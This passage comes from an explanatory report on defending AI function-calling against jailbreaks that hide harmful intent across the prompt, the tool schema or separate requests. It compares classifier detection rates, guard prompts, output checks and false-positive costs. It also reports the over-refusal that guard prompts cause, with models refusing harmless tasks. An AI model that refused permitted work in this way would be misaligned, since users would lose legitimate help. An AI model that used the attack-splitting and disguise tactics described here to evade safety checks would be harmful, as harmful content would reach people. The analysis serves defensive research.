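| Intent spread over prompt and schema, schema checked | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Intent spread over prompt and schema, both checked | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Intent spread over two requests, latest request checked | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

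Reading the right field solves most of the problem when a schema is openly harmful. If harmful intent is spread across two fields, reading both helps, but the checker still has to work out what they mean together. The study's text gives GPT-4o's detection rate for this joint check as 18.5%, while its table gives 24.2%. Both rates are too low for the check to protect a service on its own.

Zhang and colleagues convert detection into attack success with a simple formula:

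remaining success = (1 − detection rate) × undefended success

The spread attack succeeded on 99.8% of requests to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With a detection rate of 28.6%, about 71% of requests would still succeed undetected (0.714 × 99.8%). With a detection rate of 24.2%, about 76% would. When the attacker divides the material between two requests, GPT-4o's 5.3% detection rate would leave about 95% undetected.

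The formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch attacks that would have worked and attacks that would have failed anyway. This assumption hardly matters when nearly all undefended attacks succeed. But if half of the attacks would have worked and the checker caught 24% of all attacks, the formula would give a success rate of 38%. The true rate could be from 26%, if every detected attack would have worked, to 50%, if none would have.

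A checker that read the whole conversation would process both requests together, but Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical. No one can predict which turn will matter, so the checker has to reread everything at each turn. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a 40-turn conversation contains 20,000 tokens, but the checker processes 410,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the checker would need to be about as capable as the main model to connect details from distant turns.

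Reading a limited history is practical, since Zhang, Shen and colleagues' guard already reads 20 earlier steps. None of these studies tested such a guard against schema attacks, though, and detection rates were low even when all the text was in one request, which suggests that history alone won't be enough.

### Asking the model to check itself

A developer can also instruct the main model to look for harm in every field. Liu and colleagues did this with a guard prompt in July 2026. It tells the model to consider the messages, history, tool definitions, schemas, arguments and tool outputs together, and to refuse if it finds harmful intent. These are the success rates of their function-call attack and of Wu and colleagues' 2024 attack on SafeBench-Tiny:

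| Model | Liu and colleagues' attack, no guard prompt | With guard prompt | 2024 attack, no guard prompt | With guard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 20% | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 92% | 98% | 44% |

The guard prompt gives the model no new information, so it works only if the model recognizes the harm and follows the instruction to refuse. A separate classifier has the advantage that the caller's tool rules don't apply to it.

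Narrower defenses did much less on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the attack succeeded 98% of the time without any defense. A reminder to check the user's prompt for harm reduced the success rate to 82%, and a separate check of the input by GPT-5.4-Nano reduced it to 96%. Combining both with a limit on response length and less randomness in sampling reduced it to 78%.

The drop from 82% with the reminder to 0% with the guard prompt suggests that covering the whole context helps. But some of the improvement may come from the guard prompt's warning about the kinds of disguise this attack uses, such as presenting a harmful request as a test. An attacker could switch to another disguise, and Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to the guard prompt.

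The guard prompt also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues measured this for two models, using 258 ordinary function-call tasks and 176 legitimate tasks that look sensitive.

| Model | Ordinary tasks refused, before | After | Sensitive-looking tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.2% | 22.7% |

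The prompt stopped both attacks on GPT-5.4 but made it refuse about one in 18 ordinary tasks. GPT-4o refused fewer harmless tasks but gained little protection. The paper doesn't give refusal rates on harmless tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how much harmless work that model would refuse in achieving the 0% result.

### Checking the finished output

An attacker can hide a request by splitting it up, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some readable form. An output check therefore runs on the assembled text, which a prompt or schema check has to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested their spread attack only against prompt and schema checks, so their detection rates don't show how well an output classifier would do.

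One objection to output checks is that they are slow, costly and prone to false positives. Another is that a safety report can look identical to the output of a successful attack, so a classifier that reads only the output must either block legitimate research or let the attack through.

That reasoning is sound, but it is weaker as an argument against output checks, because almost any classifier will mistake some harmless uses for harmful ones. Blocking both texts is the sensible choice for most services, since detailed weapon instructions are just as dangerous inside a safety report. The few customers who need such outputs can apply for an exemption, which lets the service rely on their identity instead of guessing from the text.

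In less extreme cases, it helps to classify the output together with the request, as Llama Guard does. "Yes, but only the second one" means nothing without the question, and a list of chemicals may be part of a school safety lesson. The request can also mislead the classifier, because an attacker can describe any request as research. A classifier should use the request to interpret unclear outputs but flag clearly harmful ones regardless of the request.

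Deployers can also combine checks before and after generation. If a joint prompt and schema check caught 24% of spread attacks and an output check caught 90% of the rest, about 8% would get through. The 90% is only an illustration, and more attacks would get through if both checks missed the same ones.

### False positives at a million calls a day

Suppose a service processes a million function calls a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

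| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All calls | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged calls are harmful, a precision of about 8%. If the service blocks every flagged call, it stops 11 harmless calls for each harmful one. If a person spends one minute on each flag, reviewing them takes about 180 hours a day.

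Checking each field separately produces more false positives. With ten fields per call and an independent 1% false-positive rate for each, the service would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless calls, about 95,500 a day. Checking the joined text once avoids most of this increase, which is another reason to change AWS's sample code.

Benchmarks overstate precision because they contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. TS-Guard's precision was 96% on Agent Security Bench, where almost half of the steps were unsafe. With the same detection and false-positive rates, its precision would be about 2% on traffic that is 0.1% harmful. Safe steps in real traffic may be easier to recognize, but a deployer would have to run the classifier on a sample of its own calls to find out.

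A second, more thorough classifier can reduce false positives without reading all the traffic. Suppose it reads only the 10,890 flagged calls, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. It then passes on 855 harmful calls and about 500 harmless ones, so precision rises to 63%. The two stages together catch 85.5% of harmful calls, compared with 90% for the first stage alone. The service can hold just the flagged calls while the second classifier runs, so only about 1% of all calls take longer.

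Scores let applications treat clear and doubtful cases differently. In June 2026, Amazon added an interface that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm, and the application decides how to act on it. Jinno (2026), in *InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, suggests using the scores to choose between blocking, warning and passing.

The right thresholds may depend on the language. In Jinno's trial, four of the five Japanese sentences scored lower than their English versions. One insult scored 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a service that blocked at 0.5 would have stopped only the English version.
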